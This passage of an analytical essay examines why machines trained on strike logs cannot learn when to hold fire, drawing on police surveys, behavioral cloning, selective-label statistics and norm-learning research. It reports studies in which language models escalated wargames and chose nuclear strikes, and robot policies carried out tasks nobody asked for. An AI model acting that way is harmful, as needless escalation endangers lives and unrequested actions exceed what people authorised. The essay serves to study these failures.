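These reports would be more useful than millions of tagged tanks for teaching a machine when to hold fire at a checkpoint. In many of them, soldiers with loaded weapons and a reason to fear the car took a step short of killing and wrote it down. The reports weaken the argument's first premise only for encounters in which doctrine requires soldiers to do something visible, such as waving at the car, before they kill. Drone crews have no equivalent step.

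### Asking the people who held fire

Police researchers have tried to recover the missing cases by asking officers about them. In the best-known survey, 295 American officers with an average of 17 years' service filled in a confidential questionnaire. About 70 percent had been in a situation where they could lawfully have fired and chose not to. According to *The rarity of deadly force*, an article on the police news site Police1, the officers reported 1,189 situations in which deadly force was justified. They fired in 87 and held fire in 1,102, or 93 percent.

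Four people with careers in law enforcement ran the survey during training courses they taught under a Justice Department grant. The courses were held at ten sites with about 50 participants each, so roughly six in ten participants seem to have answered. The respondents were all officers attending a course on the use of force, so they were not a random sample of the country's police.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not check the officers' answers against official reports. Shootings produce files that investigators keep for years, and an officer is unlikely to forget one. For the 1,102 cases in which officers held fire, the only evidence is their memory, and each officer judged for himself whether he could lawfully have fired. The finding that officers held fire far more often than they fired is fairly robust to errors of this kind. If half of the 1,102 cases were not really opportunities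 to fire, the share in which officers held fire would fall to 86 percent. If officers had forgotten as many such cases as they reported, it would rise to 96 percent.

We can less safely assume that the officers were right about the law. *Use of Deadly Force by Police Officers* (Binder, Scharf and Galvin, 1983) found that many officers had limited knowledge of the law and policy on deadly force. Training may have improved in the generation between that study and the later survey, but the survey's denominator still depends on officers knowing when they could legally have fired.

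The survey also did not cover the officers' reasons for holding back, so 93 percent is a rate of forgone lawful shots that includes both the officer who took pity and the one who was waiting for a clearer line. Even if the figure were exact, a learner could not do much with it, because it is a single number and the 1,102 situations behind it are not described. An officer's own account can contain much more. One officer wrote in Police1 about an encounter whose details no fire log would have contained. A suspect in an attempted murder was heading for an open door. The officer's safety was off, his finger was moving toward the trigger, and state law allowed him to fire, but he gave a further warning that he did not owe.

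Binder and colleagues had gone further, with a design that later work on restraint could well copy. They visited 14 police departments and chose four for intensive study, where they interviewed officers who had shot at citizens during a three-year period and officers who had not shot in similar circumstances. They also read the files on both kinds of incident. So some departments did have records of incidents in which officers held fire, but the researchers were scathing about police record-keeping in general and gave up on comparing documents between cities.

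The two groups of officers differed by more than chance would explain, but the differences were "certainly not of predictive utility". This suggests it would be hard to pick out the restrained officers for a machine to copy. Detailed descriptions of the situations might still predict the decisions better than the officers' characteristics did.

More recently, *Shooting and Holding Fire in Police Work* (2022) examined the decisions of 82 officers in incidents where some officers shot and others did not. This helps establish whether an officer who held fire could have fired, since at least one officer present was able to and saw a reason to. The study found that the presence and actions of other officers could notably affect what each one did, and that officers' social roles also mattered. That complicates the comparison, because an officer who holds fire while her partner is shooting may have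 decided only that one gun was enough.

None of these police figures transfers directly to war. A police officer can generally shoot only to stop a serious threat, so nearly every lawful opportunity is a moment of danger. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy fighter who is asleep, so many lawful shots in war aren't urgent, and the survey contains almost nothing comparable. The survey's method should apply to war better than its figures do. Soldiers on patrol, like police officers, often face the same scene together, and someone could afterwards ask the ones who didn't fire. A few institutions already ask their staff to record such cases as they happen. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, for example, has a form for recording when its jailers managed to avoid using force.

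## What a copying model learns when held fire is missing from its data

In *Data-Driven Behavior Modeling of an Army Ground-Based Air Defense System (AGBADS)* (2022), Burger, Schadd and de Reus of the Dutch institute TNO used behavioral cloning to train a copying model on soldiers who operate NASAMS. NASAMS is a ground-based launcher that fires missiles to shoot down airplanes and helicopters.

The data came from the 2021 edition of Joint Project Optic Windmill, a European air defense exercise in which real crews used simulated weapons, mostly against simulated aircraft. The log contained 543 firings. Crews often launch several missiles at one target or group of targets, so the researchers combined the firings into 317 salvos. For each salvo they took snapshots from the ten minutes before the first launch, or from the time the target came into range. They used the resulting 5,537 data points,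 about 17 per salvo, to model three decisions.

| Decision | Best model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| How long to wait before firing | Off by 30 seconds on average | Off by 120 seconds, always predicting the average wait |
| How many missiles to fire | Off by 0.67 missiles | Off by 0.86, always predicting the average number |
| Which launcher to use | Right 54% of the time | Right 35% of the time, always picking the nearest |

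The timing model was the most successful, cutting the baseline's error by three quarters. The researchers consider an error of 30 seconds reasonable for targets that do not fly extremely fast.

None of the three models can be used to determine whether to fire, because every data point comes from the minutes before a missile launch. If an airliner strays into range, the timing model takes in its distance, altitude, speed, closing speed and the number of aircraft flying with it, but has no input for whose aircraft it is. The model always returns a number of seconds and cannot return "never". That number will probably fall as the airliner comes closer.

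The model estimates the wait T given the situation x and given that the crew fired. To hold fire, a machine would need P(fire | x), the probability that a crew would fire at all in situation x, but in this data that probability is 1 for every x. Testing did not expose this gap because crews had also fired at the targets the researchers kept back for the test. The 30-second figure therefore covers only aircraft that crews shot at.

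Burger and colleagues note that a crew first decides whether to engage a target and may then wait for a better moment. They modelled the choices that follow the decision to engage, and did not set out to model restraint. They wanted a tool for debriefing trainees, who could compare their timing with that of past crews, and a stand-in for a missile battery in simulated exercises. The models suit both purposes fairly well, although a trainee who shot down something he should have left alone would get feedback only on his timing. The researchers say a third possible use, advising crews in combat, would require more research and data. An adviser that always assumes a launch is coming would be dangerous in combat.

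The same exercise could have supplied some examples of held fire. Its log tracked every participating aircraft, presumably including some that flew through range without being fired on. But the log left out the battery's internal communications, and the crews probably knew about the weather and their commander's strategy, which the models weren't given. An aircraft that no one fired on might have been friendly, another battery's responsibility, or a target the crew had no permission to engage.

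### The arithmetic of a one-sided log

TNO's data contained no held fire, but a log that contains a little of it can be almost as misleading. Suppose drone crews have 1,000 opportunities to fire, and they fire 50 times and hold 950 times. If the log includes all 50 firings but only 10 of the holds, the firing rate in it is 50 out of 60, or 83 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent. Behavioral cloning reproduces the frequencies in its data, so a model trained on this log would fire five times out of six.

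This is easy to correct if we know how much is missing. Suppose there are F firings and H holds, and the log contains a share f of the firings and a share h of the holds. The odds of firing in the log are then fF/(hH), and multiplying them by h/f gives the true odds, F/H. In the example, the logged odds are 50 to 10, or 5. The log has all of the firings and 10 of the 950 holds, so h/f is 1/95. The true odds are therefore 5 × 1/95, or 1 to 19, which is a firing rate of 5 percent.

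The difficulty is finding h, the share of holds that crews log, because it cannot be calculated from a log that omits the other holds. Someone would have to decide what counts as an opportunity to fire, then watch the full video from a random sample of shifts and count the holds. Mistakes in that count would distort the corrected firing rate. If the reviewers decided that crews log 2 percent of their holds when the real figure is about 1 percent, the corrected rate would be 9 percent instead of 5. If the log has no holds, as with TNO's, the logged odds are infinite, h is zero, and the formula gives no answer.

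A worse problem arises when the chance of logging a hold depends on why the crew held. Suppose crews record a hold when they ask for clearance and a superior refuses, because a refusal has to be documented, but write nothing when they decide for themselves not to fire. Half of the 1,000 opportunities are near a school, where crews mostly make the decision themselves, and half are on an open road, where they more often ask for clearance. The log includes the location but not the reason for holding fire.

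| Place | Firings | Holds | Logged holds | Firing rate in the log | After correction by 1/95 | True firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the school | 10 | 490 | 2 | 83% | 5% | 2% |
| Open road | 40 | 460 | 8 | 83% | 5% | 8% |

The correction gets the overall rate right but loses the difference between places that we wanted the machine to learn. Crews were four times as ready to fire on the road as near the school, but a model trained on the corrected log would treat the two places alike.

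Separate logging rates for the two places, 2 in 490 and 8 in 460, would correct the table. But somebody would have to suspect that the place mattered and count the unlogged holds at each. If crews left holds unlogged for a reason the log has no column for, such as having heard a child over the radio, nobody could split the data by it. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* explains that the chance of a label can also vary from case to case in positive-unlabeled learning, where only one class carries labels.

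Even a complete log would not help with the child on the radio. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver who slows down because he sees the tail light of the car in front. If the recording leaves out the tail light, a program that copies his braking is not guaranteed to drive as well as he does, no matter how many hours of driving it trains on.

### Selective labels

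Machine learning researchers have studied a close relative of this problem since Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In that problem, a human decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. For example, a judge can find out whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only by releasing him. Medicine has an older name for the problem. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), researchers on diagnosis call it verification bias, because doctors confirm who has a disease only among the patients they choose to test.

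Courts at least record both decisions, but when soldiers hold fire, the decision is often missing along with the outcome. Investigators may be able to establish after a strike whether the person killed was a fighter. If the crew holds fire, the person walks away and usually nobody finds out. So even if armed forces began logging every hold, the records would show that a crew had spared someone, but usually not whether it was right to.

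The usual statistical corrections for selective labels assume that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is unreasonable when experts agree, since there may be whole categories of people whom no judge would release. For weapons, the restraint soldiers agree on most may therefore be the hardest to recover. If every patrol would spare a six-year-old girl with a radio, and no patrol files a report about it, the data contain no such girls. A model would have to extrapolate from the nearest cases in its data, which might be grown men with radios whom soldiers shot.

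Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. It starts with the judge who releases the most defendants and uses a model to cancel some of those releases until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares how many of the defendants released under the model and by the stricter judge went on to offend. A military version could start with the crew that fires most readily, use a model to veto some of its strikes until the firing rate matches a cautious crew's, and compare the number of civilians killed. This would be a useful test of a machine's restraint, but it would require crews that had faced similar situations and an honest investigation of every strike. It could test vetoes only on occasions when a crew had fired.

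Without such help, the data support only limited conclusions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when a decision-maker, such as a judge, sees more than the record contains, the data only narrow down how well an algorithm would do. An exact answer requires assuming that, among cases that look alike in the record, the ones that lack an outcome are random. A crew that holds fire because of something unrecorded that it heard breaks that assumption.

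### When the log contains every second

Recording everything would supply the missing examples of held fire, and drones already film most of what they see, but the examples of holding would then far outnumber the firings. Crew B, from the earlier counting example, watched armed men for 36,000 seconds and fired in four of them. A model that never fires would match crew B's decisions 99.99 percent of the time without using any of the footage. Engineers call this class imbalance, and they can counter it by making each firing count about 9,000 times as much as each second of holding. But with only four examples of firing, the model could learn to distinguish them by almost anything, including the time of day.

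More firings would help, but they would not stop the model from picking the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A program trained on video of the windshield and dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts braking extremely well. But the light comes on only after braking, so the program drives badly. If the engineers cover the dashboard, the same program drives better with less information, because it learns to watch for pedestrians.

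De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* in which a model given the car's recent path predicted unseen driving demonstrations better than a model without it. But when the models controlled the car, the one given the path averaged about 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other.

A copying model can mistake a sign that the crew has decided to fire for a reason to fire. Suppose crews switch on a laser to mark the target shortly before they fire, and the drone's display shows when the laser is on. Nobody in the archive fires with the laser off, so the model learns to hold fire when it is off. It scores very well on old footage without having learned anything about schools or children. If another system switched the laser on, the model might fire at whatever was in view.

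A copying model is especially likely to learn such shortcuts when the recorded behavior is staying still. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes an example called the inertia problem. A car waiting at a red light is stationary at nearly every recorded instant, so a program learns to stay still because the car is moving slowly, not because the light is red. It stops too often and then has trouble setting off again.

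*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the copycat problem, in which a program predicts an expert's next action by repeating the last one. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, found an extreme case in a simulated drone trained to fly through forests on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight. On expert flights it had not seen before, its speed commands were typically within 0.02 meters per second of the expert's, but it failed all 60 missions it flew itself. Replacing the camera image or the destination with one from another moment hardly changed the drone's command, while replacing its record of the previous command changed the new one by 0.85 meters per second. The drone was repeating its own last command, and when Lee removed that record, it copied its measured speed instead.

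A weapon with this fault could look very restrained, because in most seconds a crew is holding fire, just as it was a second earlier. But the same fault could make the weapon keep firing once it had started, because in a burst one shot is often followed by another in the next second.

Researchers can find out which cues a model relies on by changing them one at a time, as Lee did, but fixing the model takes further steps. De Haan and colleagues suggest either asking an expert about well-chosen situations or letting the model act and seeing how well it does. The second method is unacceptable for a weapon outside a simulator. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people were looking while they acted, which eye trackers could also collect from drone crews. Such records might show that a pilot looked at the child by the door before turning away. They would probably help less with a model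 that copies its own last action, since that action may not appear on the screen.

### Deleting the pauses

Robot builders have mostly dealt with stillness by removing it. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained several programs to make a small robot arm put a green ball in a basket. The person demonstrating had usually paused before starting, typically for 2.8 seconds. One type of program learned the pause so thoroughly that the arm failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pause from every demonstration, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150. With two other types of program, the arm started every time even with the pauses left in, so stillness in the data does not always cause freezing.

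Other projects remove more of the data. *SCAP* (2026) deletes every step, at any point in a demonstration, in which the arm and gripper barely move. This is sensible for a robot stacking blocks, because a pause is normally just the operator thinking. In footage from a drone crew, the same rule could delete twenty minutes in which the crew watched a man with a rifle and did not fire.

*CrafterDojo* (2025), which trains programs to play a survival game, treats some waiting as a skill. Half of all recorded actions were doing nothing. The paper filters out sleep and short pauses but keeps waits of 20 steps or more, because players sometimes stand beside a stone to block a skeleton's arrows. The program scored slightly better with this filter than without it. A length threshold would suit soldiers less well, because a soldier can take only half a second to decide to hold fire.

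Elsewhere the bias against inaction is explicit. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) describes programs that sometimes sat on a game's start screen and collected small rewards for staying alive. To prevent this, the researchers added demonstrations of doing nothing and ranked them below all the others. They acknowledge that doing nothing might be the best policy in extremely risky settings, which they leave to later work. War may well be one of those settings.

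Programs trained only on examples of action are very bad at holding still. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six robot control programs that take camera images and a written instruction. The training data pair each instruction with a demonstration that ends when the task is complete, so the data contain no example of being asked to wait. In a simulated kitchen, the researchers gave each program an empty instruction 200 times. Every program moved the arm every time, and five of the six completed some task nobody had asked for in 30 to 94 percent of the trials. The researchers also gave two of the programs impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese". These two never held still either, and completed one of the kitchen's ordinary tasks instead in 61 and 73 percent of trials.

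These programs were physically able to stay still but had never learned to, whereas TNO's models had no way to express staying still. Adding an instruction not to move if they had no task stopped none of the programs, and three completed more unrequested tasks than before.

The researchers then tried to fix this by adding examples of holding still. They retrained one program three times on data in which about 15 percent of the instructions were empty, vague or random, paired with a motionless arm. The retrained versions never completed a task when given such instructions, although in two of the three the arm often drifted. But when an instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen, all three moved every time and completed some task in 66 to 70 percent of trials, about as often as without the retraining. They had learned to recognize meaningless instructions, but an instruction about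 a missing object looks like an ordinary one.

Kitchen robots are very different from weapons, but the lesson probably applies to both because both would learn by cloning. An armed force that added a thousand clips of held fire to its data might get a machine that holds fire in scenes resembling those clips. If most of the clips showed children, the machine could still fire on a man carrying a wounded friend.

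A machine can also have a separate part that decides whether to act, which TNO's models lacked. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), one component of the program proposes an action at every moment, and another can veto it. The veto component still has to learn from examples of people not acting, so the same gaps in the log would impair it.

### What language models pick up from writing about war

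Large language models learn from what people chose to write down, including a great deal about war, so they offer a rough test of what a model learns from such a record. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models play wargames. In each game, one model ran all eight countries, choosing among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated early on, even when the game began without a conflict, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation in any scenario. Human players in similar games tend to be more cautious.

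Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have escalated because scholars of international relations mostly study how countries escalate, so the training data contains much more about escalation than about backing down. They say this idea still needs testing. If they are right, this is the fire log's problem on a larger scale, since a crisis that two governments quietly let drop probably produces fewer books than one that ends in war. The design of the games might also have contributed, because some of the countries had conflicting goals from the start.

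Four of the five models they tested had been trained further on human feedback, a form of preference learning. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 without that training, comes closest to showing what a model learns from text alone. In the game that began without a conflict, about 7 percent of its actions were nuclear, compared with none for GPT-4 with the feedback training and about 0.2 percent or less for the other three. The untuned model once explained a nuclear attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison suggests that feedback training removes most of any tilt toward violence that models learn from writing about war. But the untuned model was also worse at following instructions, so some of its attacks may have been closer to random errors than to imitations of what it had read.

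Newer models are still not reliably restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced their level of violence. One model seemed passive in games with no time limit but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. It might have looked restrained in a dataset that included only its open-ended games.

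Models do choose restraint when it is on a short list of options. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, each with five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. Of the eight, Google's Gemini most often chose both no escalation (58 percent of its answers) and nuclear use (1.9 percent). When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, shuffling only the order of the options, all five answers agreed for just 43 percent of the prompts. The answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has a settled tendency toward either violence or restraint.

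In moral dilemmas, language models lean the other way, toward inaction, as Cheung and colleagues (2025) found. A model that tends to answer "no" could produce the same result, so their test, as *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes it, puts each dilemma in two forms, one about acting and one about refraining. A model counts as biased only if it chooses inaction both times. *OMIT the Action* found the bias in all eight models it tested, though its strength varied widely, and prompts to consider moral principles before answering could reduce it. The safeguard matters because merely relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can change a model's moral judgments, as Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*.

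The two tilts could arise because models repeat what people write down. A moral dilemma includes a description of the choice not to act and its consequences, which accounts of war may include much less often. But the tilts could also come from differences between the tests, or from developers training chatbots to be cautious when someone asks for moral advice. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train the same model twice, once with many added accounts of crises that ended quietly, and have both versions play the same wargame.

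## When the absence of an action is evidence that it is forbidden

A copying model learns nothing from a shot that nobody fired, but people often learn from things that do not happen. A guest who has been to ten dinners at a friend's house without seeing anyone light a cigarette may guess that the house has a rule against smoking. If a machine could reason the same way about soldiers, it might learn something from a blank in the log. But the guest is also assuming that some of her friend's visitors smoke. If none of them do, she can conclude nothing about the rules from the absence of cigarettes.

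### What ten quiet encounters show

She can state her problem precisely with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence. She starts with her odds that a rule exists and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if there is a rule divided by its probability if there isn't.

Suppose drone crews have had ten opportunities to fire on armed men near a school and have never fired. If a rule forbids those shots and crews always obey it, the probability that they hold fire all ten times is 1. If there is no rule and crews fire on each occasion with probability p, that probability is (1 − p)^10. The likelihood ratio in favor of the rule is therefore 1/(1 − p)^10.

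Crews that would otherwise fire 30 percent of the time have only a 2.8 percent chance of going ten opportunities without a shot, so that outcome is about 35 times as likely if a rule forbids firing. Crews that would otherwise fire 1 percent of the time have a 90 percent chance of the same outcome, so a rule makes it only 1.1 times as likely. Someone who initially saw a 10 percent chance of a rule should raise that to about 80 percent if the crews would otherwise fire 30 percent of the time, but only to 11 percent if they would fire 1 percent of the time.

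*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* applies this analysis to human reasoning and predicts that people will find an absence more striking the less probable it was. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses Bayes' rule to examine the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. For these crews, the motto is nearly right at 1 percent but badly wrong at 30 percent.

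The 30 percent cannot be calculated from the log, because it is the rate at which crews would have fired without a rule. An analyst could borrow a rate from another setting, such as armed men on an open road, but would have to assume that crews had equally good reasons to fire in both places. The calculation also compares a rule with only one alternative. If the crews held fire because they were following the men to their commander, ten holds were as certain as they would be under a rule, and recording more holds would not help distinguish the two explanations. And if the ten occasions were really one crew watching one man on ten passes, there may have been only one decision, which gives a ratio of 1.4 to 1.

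The number of opportunities matters as much as the rate.

| Opportunities, all without firing | Ratio if crews would otherwise fire 30% of the time | Ratio if they would fire 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |
| 10 | 35 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,250 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

A strike log looks the same in every row because it contains no strikes near the school. Computing the ratio of strikes to opportunities requires the number of opportunities, which military records seldom include. Constraint inference, which implements this kind of reasoning in software, also needs that number.

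How cases get into a record also matters. *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019) adds a term to Bayes' rule that equals 1 if an observation could have entered the sample and 0 if something kept it out. In one of the paper's experiments, 100 students played scientists on an unexplored island and saw 20 small birds, all with an invented trait called plaxium blood. Some students heard that the expedition only had time to sample small birds. Others heard that it had sampled only animals that passed a screening test for plaxium blood, and they were less willing to believe that other kinds of animal had the trait. Their caution makes sense because a screening test would have picked up a lizard with plaxium blood, while an expedition that collected only small birds would never have looked at one.

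A complete strike log is like the screening test. Any strike on an ambulance would be in it, so if the log has none, crews did not strike ambulances. That suggests a rule against striking them only if crews came across ambulances and would otherwise have hit some. The lack of held shots in the log is not evidence of whether crews held fire, because the log records only strikes.

### The rule of three

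Even an accurately counted run of held shots has limits as proof. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a quick rule for complications they have not yet seen. If a complication has occurred in none of n patients, and n is above 30, the upper 95 percent limit on its probability is about 3/n. This limit is the probability p at which n patients in a row would all avoid the complication only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

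If crews held fire in all 60 of their opportunities near schools, their firing rate there could still be as high as 5 percent. A machine that fired at that rate would shoot in 50 of every 1,000 such encounters. Lowering that upper limit to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 opportunities without a shot, and no finite number would lower it to zero.

The rule of three also assumes that somebody checked all 60 cases. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody has reported a burglary. If 99 percent of the residents have answered, burglary is at least rare, but if only 10 percent have, it may not be. A crew that files "held fire" after every encounter is like a resident who answers. Most crews file nothing, and an analyst who counts a missing report as a report of no firing is making up data.

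### Learning a rule from a few examples

People learn many rules from far fewer than 60 cases. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) reports that parents seldom explain moral rules to young children and mostly just say "no!" or "don't!" Yet children as young as three have a subtle understanding of rules.

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) explains part of this with the size principle. When several hypotheses fit the evidence and one is contained in the others, the smallest is the most probable, other things being equal. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with dice. A friend owns dice with between 6 and 10 sides, picks one at random, rolls it 12 times out of sight and never gets more than a 5. Any of the dice could produce those rolls, but any given number has a 1 in 6 chance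 on the six-sided die and a 1 in 10 chance on the ten-sided one, so the 12 rolls favor the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by (10/6)^12, or about 460 to 1.

Moral rules can be nested in the same way. A child who is scolded for breaking a promise could infer a rule against breaking promises, or a wider one against letting anybody break them. If all the scoldings she hears about are for people breaking their own promises, the narrower rule is more likely to be right.

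Nichols and colleagues found that after a single violation in which somebody intentionally caused an outcome, participants inferred a rule against causing that outcome but not against allowing it. The size principle probably can't explain this by itself, since its force comes from repeated examples. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) suggests that people expect new rules to have this form because most of the rules they already know do. In its experiments, participants who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to interpret the next rule that way too. Learning a rule from one example therefore depends partly on rules learned earlier, which a machine trained on strikes would not have.

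Partington and colleagues tested the size principle on 480 adults, using an invented island shared by two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. A video showed four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labeled each one a violation. Participants then judged whether the rule covered other islanders and a visitor.

| Size of the violators' group | Trials in which participants applied the rule to that group alone |
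|---|---|
| 20% of the island | 54% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 43% |

Under the size principle, four violators who all come from a group that makes up a fifth of the island favor the narrow rule by 5^4, or 625 to 1. If the group is four fifths of the island, the ratio is only 2.4 to 1. The participants also favored the narrow rule more when the group was smaller, but the effect was much weaker than the principle predicts, and they inferred inclusive rules more often than an unbiased Bayesian model would.

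A machine that followed the size principle strictly could learn dangerously narrow prohibitions. If its files contained four reprimands, all for shooting at children, it would infer a rule that protected children but not the farmer with a hoe. Applied to a strike log, the same principle would narrow what the machine may do. Fifty strikes on armed men in open country fit the hypothesis that crews may shoot armed men in open country much better than the hypothesis that they may shoot anyone. But this inference assumes that the fifty strikes are a random sample of all the shots crews would consider acceptable. Crews fire where the enemy is, and the fighting that year may have been in open country.

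The experiments also need someone to label the violations. May objects that this evidence consists mainly of what parents or society regard as wrong, which may not be a good guide to ethics. An ordinary strike log lacks even this evidence, because nobody has marked its entries as right or wrong.

People can also infer norms from unlabeled behavior. *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* found that participants thought a norm probably existed after seeing just one group member follow it and nobody act against it. This is the most encouraging result for learning from soldiers, since nobody had to state the norm. But the participants could see someone following the norm, which a learner cannot do with a strike log that leaves out the crews who held fire.

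### Permitted unless forbidden, or forbidden unless permitted

No set of examples covers every action, so a learner needs a default for the rest. Philosophers call such a default a closure principle. Two such principles are natural liberty, which lets people do anything that no rule forbids, and residual prohibition, which lets them do only what some rule permits.

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that people use the kind of rules they have learned to infer whether an unmentioned action is allowed. Participants read about mice on a farm with several colored barns and a rule book containing only two rules. Some read that mice may enter the red barn and the yellow barn, and others read that mice may not enter them. Everyone then judged whether a mouse may enter the green barn, which neither rule mentions. Those who had read permissions inferred that the green barn was off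 limits, while those who had read prohibitions inferred that it was open.

Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the test with 80 adults, who rated how permissible the visit was on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating was 1.93 among those who had read two permissions and 5.74 among those who had read two prohibitions, though neither group had read anything about the visit.

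The effect of permissions was weaker in some earlier experiments. In one with 114 people, reported by Gaus and Nichols (2017) in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, those who had learned prohibitions clearly tended to assume that unmentioned actions were allowed, but the answers of those who had learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance. People who learn one rule of each kind tend to assume that unmentioned actions are allowed, but Nichols and Gaus found that this tendency weakens when the action might be harmful. This suggests that people would be slower to assume that an unmentioned shot is acceptable than that an unmentioned barn is.

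Stegall and colleagues also tested obligations, which are common in military orders. When the rules were that mice must visit the red and yellow barns, another 40 adults tended to think that visiting the green one was not forbidden, but 23 out of 33 children aged four to six said it was not okay. Two learners given the same orders can therefore disagree about whether an action the orders don't mention is forbidden.

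The adults' inferences are reasonable if whoever wrote the rules was knowledgeable and trying to be helpful. A helpful teacher who wanted to keep mice out of three barns would have listed all three. One of Gaus and Nichols's participants reasoned that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that." But nobody chose the entries in a strike log to teach, and crews did not leave out the school to signal that striking schools was allowed or forbidden.

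Explicit instructions can be ambiguous too. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* contrasts "Don't approach rattlesnakes", which is advice, with "Don't hit your brother", which is a rule. A learner who hears "Don't dax", where "dax" is a made-up verb, has to guess whether it is advice or a rule. Similarly, a controller who radios a pilot not to shoot may be enforcing a rule about schools, or may only want to save the missile for a better target.

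### Choosing the default for a weapon

A strike log lists what crews did, but not what they were permitted or forbidden to do. How the machine treats a case unlike any in the log therefore depends on the closure principle its designer picked. The designer may pick one without noticing, for instance by having the machine fire whenever its score for a target passes some threshold.

In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) describe two defaults for software that checks each planned action against what a person has said about it. Under "Prohibitive Closure", the software treats an action as forbidden unless it can prove that the person considers it permissible. Under "Permissive Closure", it treats an action as permissible unless it can prove that the person considers it forbidden. They recommend the prohibitive default for sensitive acts,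 such as sharing someone's private information, and the permissive default for simple acts, such as walking.

The software also has to reconcile statements that conflict. A narrow ban makes an exception to a broad permission, whichever came first, but a narrow permission makes an exception to a broad ban only if it came later. If the two only partly overlap, the ban applies to the overlap. In one test dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his taste in drinks with Socrates, and then says that his taste in juice may be shared. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the right answer is "I can't say", because Plato did not mention Socrates when he gave the permission. A chatbot built on these rules, with the prohibitive default, answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues. The researchers wrote the dialogues themselves and tested only one kind of action, sharing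 preferences, so the result shows that the logic works, but not that it would work for a weapon.

If a designer gave this software a strike log instead of a person's statements, it would have no statements to reason from. The prohibitive version would forbid every shot and the permissive version would allow every shot, regardless of the fifty strikes in the log.

The designer could count each recorded strike as permission for similar strikes and keep prohibiting everything else by default. This is probably the most sensible way to use such a log, but it adds two large assumptions. It assumes that what the crews did was acceptable, so the machine would repeat their mistakes and crimes. It also assumes a definition of "similar". If a match requires the same distance, light and clothing, the machine will almost never fire, but if any man with a rifle counts, it will fire on a farmer who carries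 one because he is worried about thieves. Olson and colleagues likewise assume that their software already has the background knowledge to work out which actions a statement covers.

Either default can lead to deaths. A machine that treats unfamiliar shots as forbidden will hold fire when attackers arrive in a kind of vehicle it has never seen, and soldiers may die. A machine that treats them as permitted may kill the girl with the radio because no one like her appears in the logs. Suppose a wrongful killing is ten times as bad as wrongly letting a fighter go, and let q be the chance that firing in an unfamiliar case would be wrong. Firing then has an expected harm of 10q and holding fire has an expected harm of 1 − q, so holding fire is better whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. We can't estimate q from the strike log, but it seems likely to exceed 9 percent for people who look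 unlike anyone crews have fired on.

Gaus and Nichols defend natural liberty by arguing that it helps open societies explore new circumstances. That is a good argument for letting people try new businesses or new ways of living, where others can learn from a failure and the person who failed can usually try something else. It is a much weaker argument for permitting killing, because the victim of a mistake cannot recover.

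In many encounters, the best policy would be for the machine to ask a person about every unfamiliar case. But jamming can cut the link and the operator may take too long to answer, so the designer would still have to choose what the machine does by default while it waits.

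## Inferring what is forbidden from chances passed up

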